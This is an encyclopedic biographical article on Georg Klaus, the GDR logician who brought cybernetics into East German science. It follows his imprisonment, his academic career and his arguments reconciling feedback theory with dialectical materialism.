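# Georg Klaus (1912–1974): communist, logician and philosopher of cybernetics in East Germany

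## Communist, prisoner and soldier, 1912–1945

Georg Klaus (1912–1974) was a philosopher and logician in the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state in East Germany from 1949 to 1990. As a young man in Nuremberg he worked for the Communist Party. He then spent years in Nazi prisons and the Dachau concentration camp, and after the war he became one of the GDR's leading philosophers. People remember him chiefly for bringing cybernetics, the general theory of control and communication, into East German science. Every contemporary the historian Segal interviewed for *Kybernetik in der DDR* (2001) credited him with the main role in this, though several had been his pupils or close collaborators. He also promoted mathematical logic and semiotics, the general theory of signs, and Eckardt, in *Stopovers at logic and cybernetics*, calls him the sole pioneer of semiotics in East Germany.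 He wrote most of his best-known books while seriously ill. According to TU Berlin's *Die Semiotik von Georg Klaus* (2012), a press release for his centenary, he was one of the few GDR philosophers with readers abroad. The papers from a centenary conference fill 599 pages, according to the Leibniz-Sozietät's *Bibliografische Angaben Band 40* (2015).

### Feedback, steering and regulation

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. In 1940 and 1941 he had worked on air defence. A gunner has to fire at the place where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, so aiming requires a prediction that is corrected each time the pilot changes course. Wiener found the same cycle of action, result and correction in animals. Also in 1948, Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of communication that made information measurable. A message that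 settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities carries one bit, and one that settles a choice among eight equally likely possibilities carries three. Cybernetics soon absorbed Shannon's theory.

Cybernetics had very broad aims from the start. Beginning in 1946, the Macy Foundation held ten conferences that brought together mathematicians, biologists and social scientists such as Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. In 1959 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, quoted by Segal, wrote that cybernetics studies systems "of any nature" that can receive, store and process information and use it for control, a definition that covers nerves, steam engines and ministries.

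The central idea is feedback, the return of a system's result to its input, so that the result changes what the system does next. Steam engines used it long before the theory existed. Two weights hang on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it slows too far, the weights drop and the valve opens again. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the correction works against the deviation. In positive feedback, the result pushes the system further in the direction it was already going, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl. The philosopher Rainer Thiel, a pupil of Klaus, makes the same distinction in *Georg Klaus, die Dialektik, die Mathematik und das lösbare Problem disziplinärer Philosophie* (2003), where he writes that a system either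 keeps itself stable or builds up and amplifies, depending on the sign of the feedback.

German engineers use two words where English often uses only "control", and Klaus's later arguments depend on the difference. *Steuerung*, translated here as steering, is control by commands fixed in advance, with no correction from the result. *Regelung*, or regulation, uses feedback to correct deviations from a goal. A heating system that turns on at six in the morning and off at nine is an example of steering. It burns the same fuel on a mild day as in a frost, and it doesn't adjust if somebody leaves a window open. A thermostat set to 20 degrees regulates the heating by repeatedly measuring the room's temperature and turning the boiler on when it is too low, so it can respond to an open window even though nobody planned for one.

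The difference is easy to write down. Under the timetable, the heat supplied is a function of the clock alone, *h* = *f*(*t*). Under a simple regulator it depends on the gap between the target temperature *T*\* and the actual temperature *T*:

*h* = *k*(*T*\* − *T*)

If *k* is one kilowatt per degree and the target is 20 degrees, a room at 17 degrees gets three kilowatts, a room at 19 gets one, and a room at 20 gets none. A household thermostat is cruder and only switches between full heat and none. Because this regulator supplies no heat at the target temperature, the room settles a little below 20 degrees in winter, when it constantly loses warmth. Somebody outside the loop has to choose the target.

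The same terms apply to an economy. Planners are steering if they issue production orders for a year and never look at what the factories produced, and they are regulating if reports from the factories change the next orders.

### Dialectical materialism and the two parties

Klaus had to fit all this into dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet bloc. Its materialist half holds that minds and ideas depend on matter, and that no spirit or god underlies it. Thiel defines the other half, dialectics, as the doctrine of the most general forms of motion in nature, society and thought. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, joined the two. Fuchs-Kittowski explains in *On the Categories of Possibility, Limiting Conditions and the Qualitative Development Stages* that, for Engels, matter can move itself and inner contradiction is the source of its development.

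Engels put the dialectical part into formulas that every student in the GDR met. One is that quantitative change turns into qualitative change, as when water heats up degree by degree and then boils. Another is that opposites interpenetrate and turn into each other, and a third is that development proceeds through contradiction. "Contradiction" here means opposed tendencies within one thing, such as the conflicting interests of owners and workers within one economy, whereas logicians use the word for asserting a sentence together with its negation. A philosopher who taught formal logic to Marxists had to keep the two senses distinct.

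Soviet writers of the early 1950s saw cybernetics as an enemy, though a science of self-correcting systems might seem a natural ally of a philosophy of self-moving matter. Segal traces their hostility partly to the Cold War, since the theory came from the United States, and partly to doctrine. Wiener treated living things and machines alike, which looked like the crude mechanical materialism that Marxists believed they had left behind. He also wrote that information is neither matter nor energy and that any materialism that ignored this could not survive. The theory assumed an environment that nobody could fully predict, whereas orthodox Marxists insisted on determinism. It also raised an economic worry, because a self-regulating system sounds much like a market.

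Baker's *Red Helmsman* describes how GDR officials disapproved of cybernetics in the 1950s, but by the 1960s it had become one of the major philosophical currents among the party's intellectuals.

Klaus belonged to two organisations referred to as "the party". Before the war he worked for the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), both while it was a mass party and after it became illegal under Hitler. In 1946 the KPD and the Social Democrats in the Soviet occupation zone merged into the Socialist Unity Party (SED), which later ruled the GDR.

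### Nuremberg and Erlangen

Sources disagree on Klaus's date of birth. Some reference works give 28 December 1912. The German Literature Archive's catalogue entry, DLA Marbach's *Klaus, Georg (1912-1974)*, gives 18 December, as does an entry in a theological bibliography, IxTheo's *Klaus, Georg 1912-1974*. Both entries draw on the authority file that German libraries share, so they are not independent evidence. But both also cite a nine-page biographical sketch of Klaus from 2006, which gives readers a possible source for the earlier date. Without an entry from the Nuremberg birth register, 18 December is the better supported date.

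Klaus's father worked on the railway and his mother kept house. Segal describes the family as rather poor and says the city of Nuremberg gave the boy special support because he did so well at school. In 1932 he began to study mathematics at the University of Erlangen.

He was twenty and had studied for three semesters when the Nazis arrested him in 1933 for what Segal quotes as "illegal" membership of the KPD's district leadership in North Bavaria. Even if he enrolled in the spring of 1932, his third semester began only in the spring of 1933, after Hitler had become chancellor and the police had begun rounding up communists. So he was probably still working for the party when that work had become a crime. In those months, district leaderships generally kept scattered members in touch, collected dues, and had leaflets printed and passed on.

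Michael Franz, who studied under Klaus in Berlin, writes that the Gestapo arrested Klaus on the graver charge of high treason and that he was sentenced to two years in prison. Franz's account appears in his essay *»Die marxistischen Klassiker sind keine Kirchenväter«* (2013), whose title, "The Marxist classics are not Church Fathers", quotes Klaus. The two versions are compatible, because Nazi prosecutors regularly treated organised work for the KPD as preparation for high treason, and membership of its leadership would have fallen under that charge.

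### Prison and Dachau

After Klaus had served the two years, the police sent him to Dachau, the concentration camp near Munich, as a prisoner in "protective custody".

Protective custody (*Schutzhaft*) meant detention without trial. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, an emergency decree suspended the constitutional right to personal liberty, and the police could lock people up on their own order, without a charge, a judge or an end date. The official purpose was to protect the public, or even the prisoner, but in practice the measure let the police overrule the courts. A court had sentenced Klaus to two years, and the police then added a second punishment of whatever length they liked, for no new offence.

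Many others were treated the same way. Georg Schumann, a former communist member of the Reichstag, was arrested in 1933, sentenced to three years in August 1934, and sent to the Sachsenhausen camp after serving his sentence, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Georg Schumann*.

How long Klaus was in Dachau is uncertain. Franz writes that he was imprisoned until 1938. Other accounts put his release in April 1939 and differ on whether he spent two or three years in the camp. The disagreement over the length of his stay may stem from the one over his release date. Schumann waited about a year for a verdict. If Klaus waited as long and his two-year sentence ran from the verdict, he left prison in 1936, so a release in 1938 would mean two years in Dachau and a release in April 1939 about three. If the sentence ran from his arrest, he reached Dachau in 1935, and three years there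 would end in 1938. Two years in prison and three in the camp fit a release in 1939 only if he spent the remaining months awaiting trial. April 1939 is the more exact date, and people do not usually invent a month. Franz knew Klaus, but was writing some 75 years after the event. An entry in the camp's registers would settle the release date.

In 1960 Klaus published a 19-page account of these years in a chess anthology. Its title, "Erlebte Schachnovelle" (roughly "A Chess Story Lived Through"), refers to Stefan Zweig's novella *Schachnovelle*, in which a prisoner of the Gestapo, alone in a room with nothing to read or do, steals a book of chess games and plays them through in his head. According to Segal, Klaus described a painful period of his life in which blindfold chess, played from memory without seeing a board, kept him sane. Segal places these games in Dachau and says that things went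 just as in Zweig. This slightly overstates the likeness, because in the novella chess first rescues the prisoner and then, when he starts playing against himself, drives him into a breakdown.

The text needs some care as evidence, because Klaus wrote it more than twenty years after his release, with a famous work of fiction as his model. Franz classes it as an excursion into narrative prose. The details may owe something to Zweig, but this doesn't cast doubt on the chess itself, since Klaus was a strong player before his arrest. Michael Eckardt reused the title for his 2006 biographical sketch of Klaus, in a collection on socialists in Thuringia (the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *Gelebte Ideen Inhalt* lists the chapters).

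Segal also suggests that Klaus's interest in formal logic seems to have come from those blindfold chess games. A blindfold player works from positions and rules without seeing the pieces, much as a logician manipulates formulas. But Klaus had chosen to study mathematics in 1932, before he was imprisoned, and a taste for formal structure could explain both the chess and the logic. Imprisonment may have sharpened an interest he already had.

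Outside prison, he was a serious chess player. He started in 1928 at a workers' chess club in Nuremberg, moved to the Noris club and won the Franconian championship in 1933. In the summer of 1942 he shared second place in the German championship at Bad Oeynhausen. He headed the GDR's chess organisation in 1953 and 1954, and in 1965 he published an article on the world champion Emanuel Lasker as a philosophical forerunner of game theory.

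Klaus's years in prison and Dachau later helped him politically. According to Thiel, he could pursue an unpopular mixture of mathematics and philosophy in the GDR, despite his comrades' suspicion, because he was an old communist who had fought Hitler.

### Factory, front and captivity

After Dachau, Klaus worked in a pencil factory. Some accounts place it in Kassel, while others name Faber-Castell or Schwan, both from the Nuremberg area. Nuremberg is more likely, because he also went back to playing for the Noris club there.

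Klaus, who had gone to prison for the Communist Party, was drafted into the German army in October 1942 and sent to the Eastern Front against the Red Army in March 1943. He fought around Kharkov in Ukraine and, in July, at Kursk, where the Germans mounted their last great offensive in the east. He was severely wounded that year, received the Iron Cross, second class, and the silver wound badge, and spent several weeks in a military hospital at Bad Blankenburg in Thuringia. By November he was well enough to play in a tournament at Krynica in occupied Poland, where he came fourth.

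In March 1945 he was at the front again, this time in the west, and the Americans took him prisoner. They held him from April in Camp 2227 at Ostend, Belgium, and released him on 2 September. He was 32 and had studied mathematics for three semesters, but had no degree.

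## Jena and the Berlin chair in logic, 1945–1959

After his release Klaus went back to Nuremberg, but he soon moved to Bad Blankenburg in Thuringia, in the Soviet occupation zone, where he had been in hospital in 1943. Franz dates the move to 1945 and attributes it to family reasons. According to Baker, Klaus stayed in Bavaria until 1947, campaigned there for a merger of the KPD and the Social Democrats, and then went east to study. The earlier date is more likely, because Klaus became a party functionary in Sonneberg, a Thuringian town just across the border from Bavaria, in February 1946, two months before the merger in the Soviet zone. Baker's 1947 may be the year Klaus moved from Sonneberg to the University of Jena.

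Klaus had little formal training. Thiel's *Die Pattern der Dialektik als gemeinsamer Gegenstand von Philosophie, Mathematik und Kybernetik* (2001) reports that he taught himself algebra in his cell while awaiting trial, and that his mathematics professor at Erlangen asked unsuccessfully for his release. In Dachau he could not study. At Jena he started again with textbooks on advanced calculus from the mathematical institute's library, and read Hegel and Marx alongside them.

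In 1948 Klaus took his doctorate with *Die erkenntnistheoretische Isomorphierelation* ("The Isomorphism Relation in the Theory of Knowledge"). His supervisor was Max Bense, a philosopher trained in mathematics and physics who later applied information theory to art. Bense soon left for the West, and Franz insists that he had to leave Jena under pressure. Klaus stayed, and Franz writes that the SED's gradual loss of internal democracy sobered him without changing his mind. He kept some ties to Bense's thinking, but Thiel recalls that he spoke of Bense only in a small circle.

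Sources disagree on the field of Klaus's 1948 doctorate. Segal says it was in pedagogy, while CERL's library authority record, *Klaus, Georg*, gives his title as "Prof. Dr. phil. habil.", which implies philosophy. Segal is probably right, because a cataloguer could easily assume that a philosopher's degree was in philosophy, but someone is unlikely to have invented one in pedagogy.

### What isomorphism means

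Two systems are isomorphic if they have the same pattern of relations. Take three Thuringian towns, Jena, Weimar and Erfurt, and three dots on a map. Jena lies east of Weimar, and Weimar lies east of Erfurt. On the map, Jena's dot is to the right of Weimar's, which is to the right of Erfurt's. In general, a one-to-one matching *f* is an isomorphism if, for every pair *x* and *y*,

*x* is east of *y* exactly when *f*(*x*) is to the right of *f*(*y*).

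Swapping the dots for Jena and Weimar would break the condition. The paper doesn't need streets or inhabitants to meet it. A column of three numbers would also meet it, with "greater than" in place of "to the right of".

This gives a precise meaning to the claim, which Marxists had inherited from Lenin, that the mind reflects the world. Reflection could mean that thoughts preserve relations between things, as the map does. It can't mean likeness in every respect, because a thought about a river, for example, is not wet.

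Isomorphism, the subject of Klaus's thesis, also leads to cybernetics, whose task Baker describes as looking for isomorphic relations between the organisation of social, biological and mechanical systems. The steam engine's governor and the household thermostat are an example. Engine speed corresponds to room temperature, the swinging weights to the thermometer, and the steam valve to the boiler switch. In both systems, a rise in the first quantity moves the second part, which operates the third and brings that quantity back down.

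An isomorphism is informative only if it's clear in advance which relations count. Otherwise, someone could match any three things with any other three by choosing the relations afterwards. This applies as much to diagrams of a society as to maps.

### The quarrel over logic

In 1950 Klaus completed his habilitation, the higher thesis that qualifies a German scholar for a professorship, on Kant's early writings. Franz places it in Berlin, while other accounts place it in Jena. Berlin seems slightly more likely, because Klaus worked in Jena and a biographer could easily have assumed that he completed the habilitation there, while the opposite mistake is harder to explain. Only the university files could settle the question.

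Kant's early essay of 1763 bears directly on the quarrel that followed. In it he distinguished logical contradiction from what he called real opposition, in which two forces work against each other. If the wind drives a ship west and a current carries it east with equal strength, the ship stays where it is, and describing this involves no contradiction.

Klaus became professor of dialectical materialism at Jena and dean of the faculty of social sciences. Thiel recalls that in 1951 Klaus's introduction to the history of philosophy drew hundreds of listeners to the university's largest hall. Klaus also took turns with two older professors, Hermann Johannsen and Paul F. Linke, at teaching logic to first-year students. Each had his own conception of the subject, so what students learned depended on who taught it that year.

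Jena had been the home of Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of mathematical logic, which writes statements as formulas and tests arguments by fixed rules. Many Marxists distrusted this formal logic. Engels had written that motion is a contradiction, because a moving body is in one place and in another at the same instant. The rules of formal logic forbid asserting both a statement and its negation. Formal logic therefore seemed to suit only things at rest, and thinking about a changing world seemed to require a higher, dialectical logic. Critics also complained that formal logic ignores the content of thought.

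Logicians have a strong reply to the first point. Suppose that *p* and not-*p* are both true. Since *p* is true, "*p* or *q*" is true, whatever *q* may be. But not-*p* rules out *p*, so *q* must be true. Anyone who accepts one contradiction can therefore prove anything, including claims that Marxists reject. A Marxist who wants to keep both dialectics and logic has to treat dialectical contradictions as Kant treated the ship, as something that can be described consistently.

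The second complaint also has an answer. *Logik* (1966), an entry in a GDR dictionary of Marxist-Leninist philosophy, treats it as a misunderstanding, because logical forms hold for every content and so must be indifferent to any particular one. An official reference work could print that in 1966, but the matter had still been open fifteen years earlier.

Philosophers and logicians met in Jena on 17 and 18 November 1951 to debate the issue. Franz writes that Klaus called for the promotion of mathematical logic, which put him at odds with a vulgarised dialectics that had official party support. It also brought him close to analytic philosophy, the mainly English-speaking tradition that works through logic and the analysis of language. The party daily *Neues Deutschland* reported on the meeting ten days later in *Die philosophische Konferenz in Jena* (1951), with a subtitle praising the "fruitful"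 discussion. The proceedings reached Japan, where Marxists were having a similar argument. 牧野 (Makino) lists them among the literature on that dispute in *戦後日本における論理学論争 (上)*.

Klaus got into trouble over the conference, though apparently not for his views on logic. Party delegates at the university criticised his "wrong method of discussion" with scholars outside the party, and *Neuer Weg* (1952), an SED journal, endorsed the rebuke as sharp but helpful. The party still needed these scholars, and the same article cited Stalin's remark that no science can develop without a struggle of opinions. Klaus's case for logic went against the dialectics the party preferred, and he seems to have offended non-party colleagues who might have agreed with him.

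*Die Logik-Debatte in der Frühphase der DDR-Philosophie, 1951–1958* (2013) concludes that the independent academics prevailed over the official SED position in the debate over logic, an outcome without parallel in the history of GDR philosophy. Klaus was not clearly on either side, since he was a loyal party member who defended the academics' subject.

### Humboldt University

In 1953 Klaus moved to the chair of logic and epistemology at Humboldt University in East Berlin. He also became director of its philosophy institute. The lawyer Walter Neye was the university's rector when Klaus arrived, and Franz refers to Klaus only as head of the institute, so Baker is mistaken in writing that Klaus was rector.

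His colleagues there included Klaus Zweiling, a physicist who had taken his doctorate under Max Born and taught dialectical materialism; Heinrich Simon, who lectured on medieval Arabic philosophy; and Gottfried Stiehler, who ran seminars on Hegel that students dreaded. Segal points out that Klaus, unusually for the holder of an important chair, had never lived in the Soviet Union and knew no Russian. He read English and French fluently.

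Despite his record of resistance, Klaus could not protect his student Thiel. The party expelled Thiel in 1952 for opposing the dogmatism of Erich Honecker, then head of the state youth organisation, and Thiel had to give up philosophy. In 1953 Klaus gave him his old mathematics textbooks, with a dedication about polishing up his mathematics. Thiel worked on building sites until the party readmitted him in 1955, and he later wrote his doctorate under Klaus.

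Klaus's textbook *Einführung in die formale Logik* ("Introduction to Formal Logic") came out in 1958. He and his allies wanted schools to teach logic again, which surprised Western observers, according to Franz.

His other large book of these years, *Jesuiten, Gott, Materie* ("Jesuits, God, Matter", 1957), was a polemic against Gustav Wetter, a Jesuit who had written a widely read critical study of Soviet philosophy. In the subtitle, Klaus accuses Wetter of a "revolt against reason and science". Baker describes Klaus's work before cybernetics as concerned with materialism and with attacks on logical positivism, the school that accepted only logic and testable statements as knowledge, and he cites this book as typical. Yet Franz remembers a teacher who approached that school without ideological bias. The two accounts are compatible, since Klaus could reject the positivists' philosophy in print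 and still use their logic, and his reputation for fighting Jesuits gave him more freedom to do so.

### First steps in cybernetics

The earliest trace of cybernetics that Segal found in the GDR is a German translation of an article by the Soviet writer Mikhail Yaroshevsky, which denounced it as a "science" of obscurantists. The original appeared in April 1952 and the translation a month later. The campaign against cybernetics came mostly from scholars in the humanities, and Soviet scientists could work on the same problems if they avoided the word. The 1953 Russian translation of Shannon's theory left out the terms "information", "entropy" and even "mathematical".

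Klaus may already have been reading Wiener. Thiel writes that Klaus got hold of *Cybernetics* in the early 1950s, a "miracle" that his position as dean made easier. When Segal interviewed him, Thiel gave the date as 1952, but only as a guess.

The official mood changed on 19 November 1954, when the philosopher Arnošt Kolman lectured in Moscow at the Soviet Central Committee's Academy of Social Sciences. Kolman was an unlikely defender of cybernetics, since he had been a feared Stalinist and had sided with Trofim Lysenko, whose politically backed doctrines ruined Soviet genetics, against Kolmogorov's use of statistics. He remarked that "nothing is easier than to declare cybernetics to be a mystification", but argued that the Americans would hardly found institutes and spend enormous sums just to discredit Soviet psychology when cheaper propaganda was available. The argument showed only that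 the Americans took cybernetics seriously, not that it was true, but that was enough for an audience worried about falling behind the United States. Kolman supported it with passages from Marx, Engels, Lenin and Stalin.

Klaus had the lecture printed in 1955 in a supplement to *Forum*, the East German student paper. This let him introduce the subject to students without defending it himself, because a speaker at a Soviet party academy had already defended it. The physiologist Hans Drischel later recalled that the lecture "broke the ice".

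Two years later Klaus addressed cybernetics in his own name in the lecture *Elektronengehirn gegen Menschengehirn?* ("Electronic Brain against Human Brain?"), which appeared as a book in 1957. Segal counts it as the first original East German contribution to cybernetics. Klaus presented the subject as a theory of the new computing machines and, like Kolman, compared its importance to that of atomic energy. He argued both against people who reduced human beings to mechanisms and against those who rejected cybernetics in the name of a false dialectics.

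In 1958 he took the case to the party itself, in *Einheit*, the theoretical journal of the SED's Central Committee. Segal reads the article as a deliberate strategy of persuasion. The word "cybernetics" appears only after seven pages on Marx and the Soviet Union. Klaus compared three computers by the number of multiplications they could do in a second:

| Computer | Location | Multiplications per second |
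|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | United States | 250 |
| BESK | Stockholm | 3,000 |
| BESM | Moscow | 8,000 |

In Klaus's comparison, the Soviet BESM comes out 32 times as fast as the American ENIAC, but BESM dated from the early 1950s and ENIAC from 1945. He also claimed that the Americans could not have developed the atomic bomb without ENIAC, which is wrong, because they had used the bomb before the machine was finished. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was a better example. The Soviet Union had launched it in October 1957, and Klaus said this would have been impossible without computers.

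Only then did he come to information theory. He explained that mathematics can measure information and that the measure is formally a negative entropy. Entropy is the physicist's measure of disorder. In Shannon's theory, a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a surprising message carries more than an expected one. The average over all possible messages is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

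and the formula for the entropy of a gas has the same shape. Suppose that a factory delivers on time seven times out of eight. A report of a late delivery then carries three bits, a report of a punctual one carries about 0.2, and the average is just over half a bit. Klaus called the entropy negative because information reduces uncertainty.

Klaus printed Shannon's diagram of communication but left out noise, the disturbances that corrupt a message on its way. This simplified the diagram and removed the difficulty that much of Shannon's theory addresses. The last part of the article derives cybernetics from the analogy between humans, animals and machines, so ten years after his doctorate Klaus was still working with shared patterns of relations.

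### Hegel's grave and the trials

On the morning of 14 November 1956, Klaus led the institute's students through Berlin to Hegel's grave, with one police motorcycle in front and another behind. It was the 125th anniversary of Hegel's death in 1831, though Franz calls it the 150th. The students laid flowers, and some left coins on the gravestone, but nobody made a speech. Franz writes that the mood was almost cheerful because the students felt they had beaten the Stalinists who wanted Hegel out of Marxism. That afternoon the philosopher Ernst Bloch spoke to a full hall about Hegel and Marxist philosophy as an open system.

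Ten days earlier, Soviet tanks had entered Budapest to crush the Hungarian uprising. Students at the institute argued about it fiercely, and early in 1957 some of them wrote a paper that blamed the uprising on the systematic suppression of free public debate. They meant it as a proposal for reform, but the SED leadership responded with disciplinary proceedings. Four students had to interrupt their studies for several years and prove themselves in practical work. A year and a half later, three more went to prison for terms of up to six years after a show trial that the secret police had prepared.

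The repression also reached teachers. In 1958 a court sentenced Herbert Crüger, a philosophy lecturer in Berlin, to eight years for "activity hostile to the state". In *Philosophie & Philosophen in der DDR. Philosophie in Ostdeutschland nach 1989*, Pasternack counts him as the last victim in a series of trials of reform-minded intellectuals.

Klaus largely kept out of it. Franz supposes that Klaus found the students' paper naive and exposed, and that he hoped to win the leaders' trust and influence them from within. This is a pupil's generous guess. In Franz's view, the party leadership surely held Klaus, as director, chiefly responsible, so keeping quiet was also his safest course.

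Klaus fared far better than his students. *Einheit* published his article in the same year Crüger went to prison. Kurt Hager, the Politburo member in charge of ideology, once told comrades to leave Klaus in peace, according to Thiel, who gives no date. But the party dispersed the institute's teaching staff among several universities, and Klaus had to leave too. He went to the Academy of Sciences, where he took charge of its philosophy group in 1959. The move separated him from students and left him free for research. He was already ill, but in 1961 he published *Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* ("Cybernetics in Philosophical Perspective").

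## The Academy of Sciences and the cybernetics books, 1959–1967

Klaus took over the philosophy group of the Academy of Sciences in 1959. In February 1961 the Academy's secretary general, Günther Rienäcker, put him in charge of a new commission for cybernetics, with Thiel as secretary, and later that year the Academy made him a full member. Franz writes that the Academy also gave Klaus the chance to build up an institute of philosophy, but gives no dates and names no successor.

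Many of his new colleagues wanted nothing to do with cybernetics. According to Segal, the physicist Robert Rompe and the biologist Rapoport spoke against it in the Academy. Some scientists wanted to stay out of the philosophers' quarrels, and others feared that cybernetics would weaken the boundaries between their disciplines. When the Academy set up a cybernetics section in 1962, on the basis of a memorandum by Klaus, he asked the well-known mathematician Kurt Schröder to lead it, knowing that scientists would then accept it more readily. Even so, the section remained fairly isolated and mainly organised conferences. On 14 December 1962 Rienäcker wrote to the Politburo, apparently just to report that the section existed. His letter included a few lines of questions from the physicists, which were enough to turn the party apparatus against the cyberneticians.

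### Cybernetics as confirmation of Marxism

*Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* had reached its fourth edition by 1965 and also appeared in Russian. In it Klaus distinguishes four aspects of cybernetics: system, regulation, information and game theory. In a heated room, for example, the room, boiler and thermostat form a system, keeping the temperature at 20 degrees is regulation, and the thermometer reading that reaches the switch is information. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It would apply if the tenants shared one boiler and each set the heating according to what they expected the neighbours to do. Klaus thought game theory could simulate the class struggle.

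He wanted to show more than that cybernetics was compatible with dialectical materialism. He argued that it confirmed it, and he matched the central ideas of the two:

| Cybernetics | Dialectical materialism |
|---|---|
| Control loop | Dialectical unity |
| Feedback | Dialectical relation of cause and effect |
| Information | The special relations that unite matter and consciousness |

The second match is the most convincing. In the thermostat's loop, the boiler and the room act on each other, so each is both cause and effect. The third is harder to defend, because a thermostat handles information but nobody considers it conscious. Klaus could have appealed to Lenin, who suggested in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* that all matter has a capacity for reflection similar to sensation. Segal counts the book among the works Klaus quoted most.

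Klaus also had to explain how information, which Wiener had distinguished from matter and energy, could exist in a wholly material world. Baker finds Klaus's answer in a later dictionary entry, where he calls information a property of properties. In a signal lamp, for example, brightness is a property of the lamp, and the rhythm of the flashes is a property of the brightness. A whistle can repeat the same rhythm in sound. Information can therefore pass between carriers, but it can't exist without one, which makes it compatible with materialism.

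His reply to the old objection about determinism was weaker. He argued that control loops confirmed determinism because they keep a system stable despite noise and outside disturbances. But a thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees whether the weather follows strict laws or pure chance, so the predictable room temperature doesn't show which of the two governs the weather.

In the book, Klaus called the various outputs of linear feedback systems mathematical representations of certain types of dialectical contradiction. Thiel quotes him as adding, explicitly as a hypothesis, that all dialectical contradictions can be modelled mathematically.

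A simple system shows what he had in mind. Let *x* be its deviation from the target, and suppose that at every step it makes a correction of *c* times the deviation, in the opposite direction:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *c* *x*ₙ = (1 − *c*) *x*ₙ

If the system starts eight units above the target and *c* is 0.5, the deviations run 8, 4, 2, 1 and shrink toward zero. If *c* is 1.5, they run 8, −4, 2, −1, so the system overshoots each time but still settles. If *c* is 2.5, they run 8, −12, 18, −27, and the corrections themselves make the system unstable. In all three cases two opposed tendencies work within one system, and as with Kant's ship, the description contains no logical contradiction.

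Klaus applied the third case to history. Baker quotes Klaus's dictionary of cybernetics on oscillations that grow until the system passes its limits of stability and "its quality is destroyed". On this account, a revolution occurs when capitalism can no longer absorb the workers' struggle. This is a vivid picture of how quantity turns into quality, but the equation does not specify what to measure in a society or how large *c* is.

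Thiel recalls a young philosopher who publicly attacked the idea, arguing that mathematics is at bottom set theory, in which an object either belongs to a set or does not, and is therefore the opposite of dialectics. Thiel replies that the critic had quoted only the first page of a textbook, and that algebra, geometry and calculus show much better what mathematics is. The equation above supports Thiel, since it obeys either-or logic at every step and still describes opposed tendencies. A bigger problem is the word "all", because nobody can test the hypothesis without an independent list of dialectical contradictions. Its defenders can always say that a contradiction nobody has modelled will be modelled later, or was never a real contradiction.

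### The critics

Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, then a young philosopher trained in biology, wrote a review of the book for the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie*, the GDR's main philosophical journal. He meant it to help overcome dogmatism in philosophy. He criticized the party's doctrinaire social theorists, but he also accused Klaus of being dogmatic himself in how he introduced cybernetics. The journal never printed the review, and Segal knows it from Fuchs-Kittowski's private papers.

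The charge had some basis. Segal reads Klaus as arguing that a "bourgeois" cyberneticist develops dialectical materialism without knowing it. This reasoning allows every result to count as a success for the doctrine, whatever its discoverer believed, and none to count against it. But Fuchs-Kittowski was not a neutral observer, because he took his doctorate under the philosopher Hermann Ley, whom Segal calls Klaus's irreconcilable opponent.

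Ley attacked from the other side. In *Dämon Technik?* ("Technology, a Demon?", 1961), which Baker quotes, he treated cybernetics as a product of bourgeois thinking and wrote that Wiener had made a fetish of information technique and had left science for a false utopia. Klaus largely accepted the premise that science serves the ruling class, but used it to defend cybernetics. In *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* ("Cybernetics and Society", 1964) he argued that private ownership obstructs the full use of cybernetics, so only socialist countries can develop it properly. On this view, any bourgeois flaw in the science was a reason for the GDR to develop a socialist version. The argument was politically clever, but it did not answer Ley's more interesting complaint that Wiener reduced human beings to a technical problem.

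### Machines with a model of the world

On 15 October 1960 Klaus published an article in *Neues Deutschland* about control loops and organisms. One section was headed "Confirmation of dialectical materialism", and in another he tried to prove that robots cannot think dialectically. According to Segal, the article's message was that cybernetics serves philosophy but cannot replace it.

Klaus later rated the abilities of thinking machines more highly. He took the main idea of his later account, the internal model, from the West German engineer Karl Steinbuch. A system with such a model tries out several actions on a representation of its surroundings, compares the predicted results, and carries out only the action predicted to achieve its goal. It learns by improving the representation after successes and failures.

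Klaus compared machines whose builder has fixed their internal model once and for all to apriorism in the theory of knowledge, Kant's view that the mind brings fixed forms to experience. For example, a cart that delivers parts in a workshop might carry a fixed map of the floor. Before it moves, it runs through the possible routes on the map and chooses the shortest free one. If somebody puts a crate in the way, the cart will choose the same route and hit the crate every day. A more advanced cart marks the crate on its map after the first collision and plans a way round it. Its builder still supplies the first map and the method of correction, but experience now changes the rest. Klaus thought that a system can experiment on its model only at this stage.

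This continued his doctoral work on isomorphism. Klaus held that one can also infer things from a good model that nobody had noticed about the original. Franz thinks the internal model could have let Klaus completely give up the Marxist notion of the mind as a reflection of the world, though Klaus never said whether he wanted to.

The newspaper article and the later theory are compatible if revising a model by trial and error does not amount to dialectical thought. Klaus then needed to explain what is missing, because a machine that corrects itself through conflict with its surroundings seems a fair example of development through contradiction. The denial was also useful in 1960 because it assured readers of the party daily that no machine would take over the work of Marxist philosophers.

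### The New Economic System

The party's support for cybernetics grew out of both Soviet and East German efforts. In April 1961 Klaus brought together more than thirty scholars from many fields at a meeting on cybernetics held by *Einheit*. Thiel remembers the meeting as a kind of breakthrough. That October a Soviet party congress called for the wide use of cybernetics in industry, planning and administration, and a month later the SED's Central Committee did the same.

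In October 1962 members of the Central Committee attended a large conference on cybernetics in Berlin. Klaus told them that a theorem describes what exists, whereas an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, prompts people to act. He said this brought cybernetics close to Marx's demand that philosophers change the world and not merely interpret it. Kolman, whose lecture had opened the way for cybernetics in the 1950s, was more cautious and warned the same audience against treating every interaction as feedback.

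Walter Ulbricht, the head of the SED, told the party congress in January 1963 that cybernetics deserved special support, and Klaus wrote an article about the statement. The same year the party began the New Economic System, a reform drawn up by Erich Apel and Günter Mittag that gave enterprises more responsibility within the plan. Baker reports that Klaus advised Apel on the reform of state enterprises and sat on a working group that advised the Central Committee on science and technology.

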